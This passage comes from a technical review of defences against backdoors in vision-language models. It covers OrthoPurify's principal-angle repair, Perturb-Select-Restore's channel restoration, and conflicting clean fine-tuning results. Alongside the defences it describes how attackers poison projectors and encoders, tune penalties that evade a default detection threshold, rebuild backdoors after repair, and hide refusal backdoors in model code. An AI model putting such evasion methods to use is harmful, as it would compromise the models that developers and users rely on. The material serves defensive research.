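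The speech results are more relevant to a vision encoder that someone poisoned before the developer downloaded it. The developer would freeze the encoder and train a projector and backbone on clean data, as in the third speech experiment. Liu and Zhang did not test BadVision this way, but the emotion result gives some further reason to expect it to survive the training of a new projector, because both backdoors rely on features that the retrained components need for their ordinary task.

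An encoder trained to produce an exact sentence might lose its backdoor in the same situation, as the transcription encoder did. The encoder-only refusals in *BackdoorVLM* would be a good test, though the comparison is imperfect because a language backbone can already produce refusals, while the speech model would not ordinarily write the attacker's sentence.

The speech result for a reused projector is the least likely to carry over to vision-language models. In that experiment, clean training also changed the encoder, so the poisoned projector received different vectors from those it was trained on. LLaVA's encoder is frozen, so a poisoned projector would keep receiving the same vectors. Wang, Bai and colleagues point out that LLaVA's developers publish projector weights separately for others to reuse. A developer who places a poisoned projector between the official encoder and backbone,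 with no further training, rebuilds the poisoned model. If the developer then trains the projector and backbone on clean data, the backdoor might weaken, but the 19.1% from the speech model is not a reliable estimate of how much.

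## OrthoPurify: removing a few directions from the weight update

Replacing a whole component discards everything it learned in fine-tuning, including the ordinary task. OrthoPurify, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, instead removes only the few directions in which a suspect model's weight update differs most from an update produced by clean fine-tuning. The method stopped six attacks on the projector, and it also worked when the attacker had trained the vision encoder or the whole model. But the whole-model results don't show which component held the backdoor.

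### Comparing a poisoned update with a clean one

To make the comparison, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model separately on poisoned data and on clean data. They then took the leading input directions of each weight update, which are those of its largest pieces.

Principal angles compare the two updates' sets of directions as wholes. Comparing the directions pair by pair, in order, could mislead because two updates may respond to the same inputs but rank them differently or combine them differently.

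For example, two flat sheets that pass through each other meet along a line. That line lies in both sheets, so the first principal angle between them is 0 degrees. The second is the angle at which the sheets cross.

The same procedure works for larger sets. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction that can be built from one set and any that can be built from the other. Each subsequent angle is the smallest that remains when using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until there are as many angles as directions in each set.

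A single decomposition gives all the angles at once. If the columns of V_p are the k leading input directions of the poisoned update and those of V_c are the k leading directions of the clean one, then

V_pᵀ V_c = P · diag(cos θ₁, …, cos θₖ) · Qᵀ

where θ₁ to θₖ are the principal angles. The matrix P gives the recipe for blending the poisoned update's directions to get the one that belongs to each angle.

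In all six attacks, most of the angles were below 30 degrees, but one exceeded 70. For comparison, two random sets of ten directions in 1,024 dimensions, the input size of the projector's first matrix, would typically have all ten angles above 75 degrees. The poisoned and clean updates therefore roughly shared most of their leading directions, but at least one direction in the poisoned update was almost unrelated to anything in the clean one.

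Yang and colleagues call such directions hijacked. In their account, poisoned training diverts a few directions from the ordinary task to connecting the trigger to the attacker's output.

### The removal formula

OrthoPurify normally treats a direction as hijacked if its angle exceeds 50 degrees. It puts these directions into the columns of a matrix D and computes

repaired W = poisoned W − ΔW · D · Dᵀ

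where ΔW is the poisoned update. Multiplying by D · Dᵀ picks out the part of an input that lies along the hijacked directions. The formula thus cancels what fine-tuning changed about the response to that part, and the repaired matrix treats it exactly as the original did.

The following invented matrices show the responses to two of the many inputs of a wider matrix.

```
original W₀      poisoned update ΔW      poisoned W
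[ 1   0 ]    +       [ 2   1 ]       =    [ 3   1 ]
[ 0   1 ]            [ 1   2 ]            [ 1   3 ]
```

Suppose clean fine-tuning changes the response to the first input and to a third input not shown here, but not the response to the second. The principal angles are then 0 degrees for the first input and 90 degrees for the second, so D is the column (0, 1).

```
poisoned W         ΔW · D · Dᵀ        repaired W
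[ 3   1 ]    −      [ 0   1 ]     =    [ 3   0 ]
[ 1   3 ]           [ 0   2 ]          [ 1   1 ]
```

The first column keeps what the model learned about its task, and the second returns to its original values.

Removing the largest singular component would have given a worse result. In this update, that component responds equally to both inputs, and subtracting it takes 1.5 from every entry, leaving a matrix with rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). This matrix has lost much of the learned response to the first input, and its response to the second still differs from the original.

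### Does the backdoor need the hijacked directions?

Poisoning could make the weight update differ from clean fine-tuning in ways that the backdoor doesn't use. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found such a case in small text-only models. A statistic computed from the weight update identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but restoring all the weights it was computed from left attack success at 97%.

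Yang and colleagues found that removing the hijacked directions from the weight update reduced attack success to about zero. Keeping only those directions and discarding the rest of the update also gave low success, so the directions are necessary for the backdoor but not sufficient.

The paper's explanation is that the backdoor also uses directions that ordinary fine-tuning developed for the task. A simpler possible explanation is that the hijacked directions alone change the visual tokens too little. At the method's default settings, they made up only 3% to 15% of the update, measured by squared singular values. Scaling the kept part up to the size of the full update would help distinguish between these explanations.

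To control for the number of directions removed, a further experiment compared removing the hijacked directions with removing equally many drawn at random from the leading ones, or equally many of those most closely shared with the clean update. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO captions. Attack success is in percent, and the random column is an average over five draws.

| Attack | Directions removed | Success, hijacked removed | Success, random removed | Success, most shared removed | CIDEr, hijacked removed | CIDEr, most shared removed |
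|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 3 | 0 | 70.7 | 83.8 | 125.9 | 112.7 |
| Blended | 5 | 0 | 58.5 | 72.1 | 131.8 | 115.5 |
| WaNet | 4 | 0 | 60.2 | 0 | 126.2 | 110.3 |
| ISSBA | 6 | 0 | 36.9 | 0 | 125.1 | 115.6 |
| TrojVLM | 5 | 0 | 60.0 | 93.4 | 130.1 | 121.8 |
| VLOOD | 7 | 0 | 42.7 | 4.5 | 121.8 | 113.5 |

After random removals, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the draw. Some of this variation is unavoidable because a random draw from the leading directions can include hijacked ones. Removing the most shared directions left BadNet, Blended and TrojVLM mostly working, even though those directions held more of the update than the hijacked ones in every attack. The amount removed therefore doesn't explain why removing hijacked directions has a different effect.

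Removing the shared directions also stopped the attack completely for WaNet and ISSBA, and nearly did for VLOOD. This supports the claim that some backdoors depend on ordinary task learning. These three backdoors therefore need the shared directions as well as the hijacked ones, but removing the hijacked ones harms the captions less.

#### Why three leading components could rebuild a backdoor

The hijacked directions failed on their own, which seems to conflict with *ProjLens*, where the three largest components of each matrix rebuilt most of a refusal backdoor. However, *ProjLens* chose those components by size, from an update measured against the projector before any fine-tuning, so they could include directions that clean fine-tuning would also have produced. The three components may therefore have supplied both the hijacked directions and the task directions the backdoor relied on. No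 one has calculated principal angles for those projectors, so this explanation is untested.

Rebuilding from three components might not work for every attack. When OrthoPurify inspected only the three leading directions of each matrix, several attacks still succeeded often. Inspecting ten or more reduced the success rate of every tested attack to zero. Some of the necessary directions were evidently too small to rank in the top three, which may also be why *ProjLens* had mixed results when it removed the largest components.

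### Replacing the missing clean model

A defender who receives a suspect model usually has no clean version with the same fine-tuning. OrthoPurify approximates one by fine-tuning the original weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples, which produces what Yang and colleagues call a pseudo-benign model. This model has learned little of the task, but the method needs only the directions of its weight update, and these stabilized within about two steps.

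The paper gives a mathematical reason for expecting this. Each training step moves the weights along a gradient, which consists of an average gradient plus noise from the particular examples in that step. Averaging over T steps shrinks the noise roughly in proportion to 1/√T. If E is the remaining noise and M the average gradient, then the largest angle between their leading directions satisfies

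sin(angle) ≤ ‖E‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

where ‖E‖ is the size of the noise and σₖ and σₖ₊₁ are the kth and next singular values of M. A large gap between these values means that a few steps are enough to find the leading directions.

The argument requires the average gradient to stay the same, which is a reasonable assumption only near the start of training. It therefore explains why a short run finds the directions in which clean training begins, but only the experiments support the claim that a full run would end with the same ones.

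Low attack success is weak evidence that the substitute is accurate. A poor substitute makes more of the angles large, so the method removes more directions. In the extreme case, it would remove all the leading directions, and the backdoor would probably disappear along with much of the task learning. Consistent with this, attack success fell to zero after one step of clean fine-tuning, but clean performance stabilized only after two.

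Mismatched data also affected clean performance. With clean examples from Flickr30k instead of COCO, the BadNet attack's success rate still fell to zero, but the caption score fell from 121.5 to 111.8. With COCO examples, the score rose from 121.5 to 125.9. It was 112.0 with very short captions and 119.3 with question-answering data.

### Results on LLaVA and Qwen3-VL

The main experiments trained only the projector, or its counterpart in Qwen3-VL, and covered six attacks on two models and two tasks. OrthoPurify reduced attack success to zero in all 24 cases. Each test used 512 triggered images, so a true success rate of up to about 0.6% could have gone undetected.

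The table compares OrthoPurify with ordinary clean fine-tuning, which trained the poisoned projector for two passes over 1,000 clean examples. Each range covers the six attacks. Attack success is in percent, and the last two columns give the change in the model's score on clean images.

| Model and task | Success, no defence | Success, clean fine-tuning | Success, OrthoPurify | Score change, clean fine-tuning | Score change, OrthoPurify |
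|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, captions | 81.6–100 | 28.3–98.4 | 0 | +7.2 to +20.6 | −1.6 to +22.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, questions | 92.3–99.8 | 87.5–99.2 | 0 | −10.0 to +1.4 | −8.8 to +3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, captions | 95.7–100 | 4.9–96.1 | 0 | −18.0 to +45.5 | −5.1 to +2.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, questions | 96.8–100 | 0–94.0 | 0 | −74.9 to +0.4 | −4.3 to +2.4 |

Clean fine-tuning usually left the backdoor in LLaVA intact, but in Qwen3-VL it sometimes removed the backdoor by ruining the model. With the Blended attack on questions, for example, attack success fell to 0.2%, but the score on clean questions fell from 83.6 to 8.7.

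The removal formula suggests why training on clean data does so little to remove the backdoor in LLaVA. For a single training example, the gradient of a weight matrix is the error at its output multiplied by its input. Training on clean images therefore mostly changes how the matrix responds to the inputs those images produce. If the trigger's direction rarely occurs in these inputs, training does little to correct the response to it. OrthoPurify changes that response without an image that contains the direction.

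Pruning methods were also less reliable than OrthoPurify. Fine-Pruning, which removes units that are inactive on clean data and then retrains the rest, lowered the BadNet attack's success rate on LLaVA captions to 0.6% but left the Blended attack's at 86.9%. OrthoPurify took 46 seconds on one graphics card. Unlike CleanSight, the test-time defence by Zhang and colleagues, it adds no computation to later queries.

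#### How much ordinary learning survives

OrthoPurify raised the caption score from 125.2 to 133.1 even for a LLaVA model fine-tuned without any poisoned data. At least some of the gain in caption scores therefore has nothing to do with backdoors, although Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to repairing damage done by the backdoor.

The scores also vary between experiments. Before any defence, LLaVA with the same BadNet attack and no extra penalty scored 121.5, 112.7 and 123.1 in three parts of the paper. A change of a few points after the repair is therefore hard to interpret. Larger losses, such as the drop from 70.2 to 61.4 on question answering for LLaVA with VLOOD, are more informative.

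Restoring the official projector would be another useful comparison. It is certain to remove a projector-only backdoor, and OrthoPurify already requires the defender to have those weights. OrthoPurify is worth using only if it keeps task learning that restoring the official projector would lose. The main results compare it with four other defences but not with the official projector, so they don't show how much of that learning it keeps.

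In the test on clean models, the method found directions above the threshold in every model, although none contained a backdoor. A large principal angle therefore does not prove poisoning. Removing these directions did no harm to most of the models, but LLaVA's score on questions fell from 71.0 to 66.9.

### Results by trained component

OrthoPurify analyses each weight matrix separately, so defenders can apply it to any component that fine-tuning changed. The next table shows results for attacks that trained different parts of the model. The middle columns give attack success before and after the repair, in percent, and the last column gives caption scores before and after.

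| Weights trained | Model | BadNet success | TrojVLM success | CIDEr, BadNet / TrojVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projector | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 99.4 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 121.5 → 125.9 / 107.7 → 130.1 |
| Projector | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 129.5 → 131.2 / 127.4 → 134.6 |
| Projector | Qwen3-VL-4B | 100 → 0 | 99.8 → 0 | 62.6 → 55.0 / 60.6 → 58.4 |
| LoRA modules | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.6 | 124.4 → 123.5 / 124.5 → 124.4 |
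| Encoder and projector, 324 million weights | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 125.7 → 131.5 / 122.9 → 120.8 |
| Full model, 7.06 billion weights | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 131.2 → 133.4 / 128.5 → 134.5 |

The method worked as well on the full model as on the projector. Even with the whole model available, these two attacks evidently didn't spread their effect over many small changes, each too weak to rank among a matrix's leading directions, or at least not enough to survive the repair.

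#### The BadVision encoder

A separate test used an encoder poisoned by BadVision, which makes triggered images resemble a picture the attacker chose. OrthoPurify lowered attack success from 96.88% to 6.84%, while the caption score rose from 121.1 to 123.1. The false-alarm rate on clean images was 2.73%. If this test also used 512 images, the three percentages correspond to 496, 35 and 14 images.

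The difference between 35 and 14 is larger than chance would normally produce, so the trigger apparently still had a small effect. That effect may come from the noise itself rather than from part of the backdoor remaining in the weights, since noise like BadVision's can sometimes fool LLaVA even with its official encoder. Running the same triggered images through the official encoder would show how much of the remaining 6.84% comes from the noise alone.

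The idea of hijacking also fits BadVision less well, because its training included no captioning or question-answering task whose directions the backdoor could have taken over. The successful repair shows that a few directions per matrix accounted for most of the backdoor's effect, but not that those directions would otherwise have served an ordinary task.

#### The missing breakdown for the full model

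OrthoPurify removed the backdoor in the full-model test, but the paper doesn't report how the removed directions were distributed among the encoder, projector and backbone. LLaVA-1.5-7B has about 370 weight matrices in the layers of these three components, and OrthoPurify can remove up to ten directions from each matrix. A breakdown by component could have provided direct evidence about where a backdoor is stored when training can change the whole model.

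Even a count of the directions removed from each component would not show where the backdoor resides. Clean models also contain directions above the threshold, so many of the directions removed from a component could be unrelated to the backdoor. A more informative experiment would purify the encoder, projector and backbone one at a time, then in pairs, and measure attack success after each repair.

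In Khilar's experiments on the 32-layer text model, restoring any four neighbouring layers did not stop the backdoor, but restoring the first eight together did.

Similarly, the test on the encoder and projector shows that the repair works when both parts have changed, but not whether the backdoor used one or both.

### Attackers who know about the method

An attacker can also make a pseudo-benign model and train the backdoor to resemble it. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to the poisoned training:

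loss = ordinary loss + λ × ‖ΔW · (I − V_c V_cᵀ)‖²

Here, I is the identity matrix, and V_c holds the pseudo-benign model's leading directions. The penalty is the squared size of the part of the update that responds to any other direction. A larger λ gives the attacker more reason to keep that part small.

The table shows BadNet's success rate on LLaVA, in percent, for several penalties. The last three columns use different thresholds for treating a direction as hijacked.

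| Penalty λ | No defence | 50 degrees | 30 degrees | 20 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 97.7 | 95.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 97.7 | 96.1 | 15.6 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 99.2 | 95.3 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 93.8 | 91.4 | 10.9 | 0 |
| 0.28 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

At the default threshold of 50 degrees, the attack evaded OrthoPurify even with the weakest penalty. A threshold of 20 degrees stopped every version of the attack, and stronger penalties made the backdoor fail even without the defense. This suggests that the backdoor had to differ somewhat from clean fine-tuning, though much less than the original attacks did.

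The lower threshold could in principle hurt clean performance, because many directions that ordinary fine-tuning shares with poisoned fine-tuning may also differ by more than 20 degrees and be removed. In this experiment, caption scores ranged from 112 to 123 after the repair, compared with 113 to 125 without it. At one penalty, the score fell from 125.4 to 116.9. The default settings give no protection against this attacker, and Yang and colleagues recommend lowering the threshold as far as clean performance allows, which doesn't require the defender to know the trigger.

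A second strategy penalised the largest singular values of the update to try to push the backdoor into directions too small for OrthoPurify to inspect. The largest singular value in the projector's second matrix fell by 63%, but the attack succeeded at most 7.6% of the time after the repair.

That success came from removing more directions, with the number rising from 7 to as many as 17 out of a possible 20 in the projector's two matrices. At the strongest penalty, the repair lowered the caption score from 131.3 to 118.5. By this point, the method was removing most of the directions it inspected, so distinguishing hijacked from ordinary ones had little practical effect.

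Neither strategy penalises the principal angles themselves. In Khilar's study, adding the detection statistic directly to the poisoning loss defeated the detector without weakening the backdoor. A similar attack would be a more demanding test of OrthoPurify.

### Further training after the repair

A model may retain something useful to the attacker even when attack success falls to zero. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested this with text-only models poisoned through LoRA. In a small Qwen model, removing one direction from each trained module reduced attack success from 60.4% to zero. They then fine-tuned the repaired model on five poisoned examples, and after one pass the attack succeeded every time. The same single pass produced no successful attacks in a model that had never been poisoned, although a second pass raised that model's rate to 100% too.

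Their method removes output directions, while OrthoPurify removes input directions, and they did not test OrthoPurify's removal step. Their result is a reason to check OrthoPurify for the same weakness, but it is not evidence that OrthoPurify has that weakness.

Yang and colleagues retrained their repaired LLaVA models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Attack success rose more slowly than in models repaired by pruning, where it was high again after as few as 50 examples. They conclude that the attacker has to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. To support that conclusion, they would need to run the same test on a model fine-tuned only on clean data, which would show how quickly a new backdoor forms.

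### The need for trusted original weights

OrthoPurify requires a trustworthy copy of the weights from before the suspect fine-tuning. It subtracts these weights from the fine-tuned ones to obtain the poisoned update, and initializes the pseudo-benign model with them. If that copy already contains a backdoor, the backdoor cancels out in the subtraction and the method cannot detect it.

This could happen with BadVision if a developer downloads a poisoned encoder, keeps it frozen and trains a new projector and backbone on clean data. If the defender uses the downloaded encoder as the original, the encoder's weight update is zero, so OrthoPurify has nothing to remove. The successful BadVision test was possible because Yang and colleagues had the official encoder for comparison.

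## Perturb-Select-Restore: returning part of the projector to its original weights

OrthoPurify cancels a few directions of the weight update, whereas Perturb-Select-Restore, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, resets whole output channels. It returns 30% of a poisoned projector's channels to their pretrained values and keeps the fine-tuned values of the rest, so it is a partial swap test. Attack success fell to 1.7% or less in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. In LLaVA, however, restoring the same number of randomly chosen channels often worked nearly as well. This control is better evidence of how the projector stores a backdoor than the drop in attack success is.

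### How the method chooses channels

Liu and colleagues first compared a clean LLaVA projector with projectors poisoned by three attacks. Using clean images, they searched for the small proportional changes to each projector's weights that would most increase the model's loss. As the permitted changes grew, the loss rose more with the poisoned projectors than with the clean one. The paper doesn't report how much this fragility varies among clean projectors.

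The method uses the same idea to score single channels. Each output channel (a row of a weight matrix with its offset) produces one number, u, which the method temporarily replaces with

u × θ × (1 + δ)

where δ is a disturbance between −0.016 and 0.016, and θ is a score between 0 and 1 that starts at 1. It then repeats two steps 1,000 times on 256 clean examples:

1. Adjust every δ to increase the loss.
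2. Hold the disturbances fixed and adjust every θ to reduce

   loss with disturbance + 0.5 × loss without disturbance + 0.006 × sum of the scores

The last term lowers all the scores, while the middle term protects channels that the ordinary task depends on. The lowest scores should therefore go to channels whose disturbance does the most harm on clean images. The search requires no triggered images.

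Finally, the method discards θ and δ and restores the lowest-scoring 30% of channels in each layer. In LLaVA's projector, that is 1,229 of the 4,096 channels in each of the two layers, or about 6.3 million of the 21 million weights.

### What partial restoration preserves

The repair lowered CIDEr on captions by at most 3.5 points in LLaVA and 4.7 in Qwen3-VL, and some scores rose. Accuracy on questions fell by at most 2 points, except in the LLaVA model poisoned with VLOOD, where it fell from 41.6% to 26.6%. Before the repair, that model was already far less accurate than the others, which scored about 74%.

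Liu and colleagues also restored every channel of Qwen3-VL's projector, which necessarily removed the backdoors but lowered the caption score to 68.8. With BadNet, for example, poisoned fine-tuning had raised the score from 68.8 to 128.4, and restoring 30% of the channels lowered it only to 124.4. The partial restoration therefore removed nearly all of the backdoor while losing about 7% of the captioning gain.

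Setting the same channels to zero instead of restoring their pretrained values also stopped the attacks, but it reduced caption scores to between 97 and 118.

### Restoring random channels

*Fine-mixing* (2022) describes an earlier defence for text models that returns randomly chosen weights to their pretrained values and then fine-tunes the model on a little clean data. Restoring more weights weakened the backdoor further but also lowered clean accuracy.

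In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the random control restored as many channels per layer as the main method, with no further training. The table gives the remaining attack success rate in percent. Without a defence, every attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

| Attack | LLaVA captions, random | LLaVA captions, selected | LLaVA questions, random | Qwen3-VL captions, random | Qwen3-VL captions, selected | Qwen3-VL questions, random |
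|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 53.5 | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| Blended | 1.8 | 1.5 | 9.3 | 16.4 | 1.7 | 11.0 |
| ISSBA | 20.6 | 0 | 5.4 | 38.3 | 0 | 13.1 |
| WaNet | 16.9 | 0.6 | 53.0 | 47.6 | 0.04 | 9.3 |
| TrojVLM | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 67.8 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| VLOOD | 34.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 22.4 | 0 | 4.0 |

For BadNet on LLaVA captions, restoring a random part of the projector cut attack success from 99.38% to 0.66%, so careful selection added nothing. Selection mattered much more for VLOOD, where random restoration left attack success at 34.08%, and for Qwen3-VL captions, where BadNet still succeeded 53.52% of the time.

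#### Many channels or a few?

To see how random restoration can stop a backdoor, suppose the trigger adds 1 to each of ten channels, and the backbone outputs the attacker's phrase when the total reaches 8. Restoring any three channels lowers the total to 7, so the backdoor fails. If the trigger instead added 10 to a single channel, a random choice of three would miss that channel 70% of the time.

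LLaVA behaves more like the first case. All 12 of its random restorations, covering six attacks on two tasks, cut attack success by at least 45 percentage points. If each backdoor depended on one channel and the random selections were independent, the chance of restoring the right channel all 12 times would be about one in two million.

It is harder to rule out that a backdoor depends on a small group of channels. If it needed all of ten channels, restoring a random 30% of the projector's channels would restore at least one of those ten 97% of the time. Restoring even one should then stop the backdoor on nearly every image, but several attacks still succeeded on a fifth or a third of images. This fits better with a signal that many channels share and that becomes too weak on some images before others. It is also consistent with *ProjLens*, which found no dedicated trigger neurons.

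A backdoor can be spread across channels and still depend on only a few directions, because each direction usually affects many rows. Restoring a random 30% of the rows weakens every direction a little. If a direction's effect is spread evenly over the rows, about 84% of its length remains (√0.7 ≈ 0.84). When Yang and colleagues removed random directions instead, their results varied widely, since a random draw can miss the important ones.

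A cut this small can disable BadNet, which suggests that its signal in LLaVA was barely strong enough to work, although the cuts in the two layers also compound. Liu and colleagues don't report repeated random draws, so the differences between attacks may partly reflect which channels were drawn.

#### What the selected channels have in common

Restoring random channels kept caption scores higher than the main method did for all six attacks in both models. The channels selected by the main method therefore seem to hold more of the ordinary learning as well as more of the backdoor. They may be the channels that fine-tuning changed most. Restoring the most-changed channels would test this, but the paper doesn't include that control.

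The closest baseline, adapted from a pruning method called CLP, restores the rows with the largest weights. It reduced attack success to at most 9.9% in LLaVA, but left it at 8% to 45% in Qwen3-VL. When Qwen3-VL answered questions, the baseline did worse than random restoration against every attack.

### Why Qwen3-VL may differ

Qwen3-VL's projector has four modules. The main one feeds the start of the backbone, and the other three, called DeepStack mergers, add visual information at several depths. A trigger's signal can therefore reach the backbone by four routes. Even if random restoration weakens the signal on each route, the combined signal might still activate the backdoor.

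The architecture can't be the whole explanation, because random restoration in the same model left only 4% to 13% attack success on questions, compared with 16% to 68% on captions. Caption training may have changed Qwen3-VL's projector more, producing a stronger backdoor. The paper doesn't report the size of the weight updates, which would help test this.

Each of the four modules has two layers. When Liu and colleagues restored channels only in the first layers, captioning attacks still succeeded 83% to 98% of the time. The success rate was 31% to 67% when they restored channels only in the second layers, and at most 1.7% when they restored channels in both. They conclude that the backdoor is distributed across the projector.

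Restoring both groups resets more channels than restoring either one, so the comparison is uneven. Restoring the same total number within one group would separate the effect of location from the effect of the number of channels restored. The paper also doesn't restore one module at a time, which could show whether the backdoor enters mainly at the start of the backbone or partway up.

An attacker who knows the method might try to put the backdoor in channels it doesn't restore. Liu and colleagues tested this by simulating the repair during poisoned training. The resulting attacks succeeded at least 91% of the time before the real repair and at most 2.9% afterwards. The paper doesn't report whether these backdoors survived the simulated repair, so the attacks may have failed because their training was too weak.

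### Two papers disagree about clean fine-tuning

Liu et al. and Yang et al. both compared their methods with clean fine-tuning, which trains the poisoned projector further on clean data. The two papers share two authors and use the same six attacks, but their results for LLaVA captions conflict. The table shows attack success in percent before and after clean fine-tuning.

| Attack | Trigger | Liu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
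|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Patch | 99.4 → 99.4 | 99.4 → 98.4 |
| TrojVLM | Patch | 93.5 → 93.5 | 100 → 96.1 |
| VLOOD | Patch | 98.7 → 98.7 | 81.6 → 28.3 |
| Blended | Faint overlay | 95.4 → 0 | 97.9 → 93.2 |
| ISSBA | Invisible pattern | 97.2 → 1.8 | 98.4 → 83.6 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 92.4 → 0 | 98.6 → 96.3 |

Liu and colleagues found that patch backdoors survived almost unchanged, while Blended, ISSBA and WaNet backdoors nearly disappeared. Qwen3-VL captions show the same split. Yang and colleagues found a weaker split in Qwen3-VL, where patch triggers still succeeded 59% to 96% of the time after clean fine-tuning, compared with 5% to 37% for the other triggers. The conflict over Blended, ISSBA and WaNet is therefore mainly about LLaVA.

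The features of clean photographs may resemble an overlay or a slight warp more often than they resemble a particular noise patch. If so, clean training would more often correct the projector's response to overlay and warp triggers. But this can't be a general rule, because Blended and ISSBA still succeeded about 90% of the time on Qwen3-VL questions in tests by Liu and colleagues.

#### Comparing the training settings

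| Setting | Liu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poison rate, LLaVA captions | Not reported | 10%, or 15% for ISSBA |
| Examples used for poisoned training | Not reported | 3,000 |
| Clean examples used for the repair | Not reported | 1,000 |
| Learning rate for the repair | Not reported | 0.0002 |
| Passes through the clean data | 2 | 2 |
| Opacity of the Blended overlay | Not reported | 0.1 |
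| VLOOD's target phrase | Replaces the answer | Inserted into the answer |

Two passes through 100,000 examples would involve 100 times as many updates as two passes through 1,000. VLOOD's different target might help explain why that result conflicts in the opposite direction.

Caption scores suggest that the original training differed too. Qwen3-VL scored 67.6 after Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it without poison, close to the 68.8 that Liu and colleagues measured with the pretrained projector. Liu and colleagues' poisoned models scored 122 to 128, so their training evidently taught Qwen3-VL a caption style that Yang and colleagues' training did not.

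A higher learning rate during the repair is one possible explanation for the conflict. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022), image classifiers lost their backdoors gradually over 100 passes at a rate of 0.001 but within a single pass at 0.1. *When the World Lies* (2026) reports a similar effect in world models, networks that predict the results of an agent's actions. At a rate of 0.0001, an agent trained in the repaired model scored 952 normally and 17 when the trigger was present. At 0.003, the two scores were 648 and 670, so the trigger no longer lowered the score. But the same training cut the score of an unpoisoned control from 957 to 156.

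Liu and colleagues saw no such damage in LLaVA, where clean fine-tuning changed caption scores by at most 0.2 points. Yang and colleagues saw gains of 7 to 21 points, yet removed fewer backdoors. The small change in Liu and colleagues' scores suggests that their learning rate wasn't destructively high, but it doesn't prove that the weights barely moved, because a model already well trained on captions may have little left to gain.

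How far a repair moves the weights could matter even without visible damage. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) found that ordinary fine-tuning often leaves a model close to its poisoned weights, in a region where the backdoor still works, and that moving further away helps remove the backdoor. Measuring how far each repair moved LLaVA's projector would test this explanation.

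The poison rate is another possible explanation. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) found that clean fine-tuning removed several backdoors from image classifiers when at least 10% of the training data was poisoned but failed at 5% or less. If Liu and colleagues used a high rate, their backdoors might have been easier to remove. But this threshold does not apply directly to LLaVA, where clean fine-tuning mostly failed for Yang and colleagues at poison rates of 10% and 15%.

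Trigger strength may also differ, as it does even between closely related studies. Zhang and colleagues used an overlay twice as opaque in the CleanSight experiments as in the OrthoPurify tests. Running both clean fine-tuning procedures on the same poisoned LLaVA models would show whether the results conflict because of the fine-tuning or because of how the researchers planted the backdoors.

### What restoring the projector cannot fix

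Like OrthoPurify, Perturb-Select-Restore needs trustworthy original weights and a small set of clean examples. It also assumes the backdoor is in the projector, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested it on other components. For example, restoring projector channels would leave a BadVision encoder poisoned, and a backdoor in the backbone could survive even a complete restoration of the projector.

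Restoring weights also does not remove a backdoor in the model's code. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, July 2026) demonstrated such a backdoor for text triggers. When the question contained a chosen word, the code shifted the backbone's internal values, which made LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL refuse at least 98.7% of the time. Only one of 14 reviewers found the backdoor after a warning.
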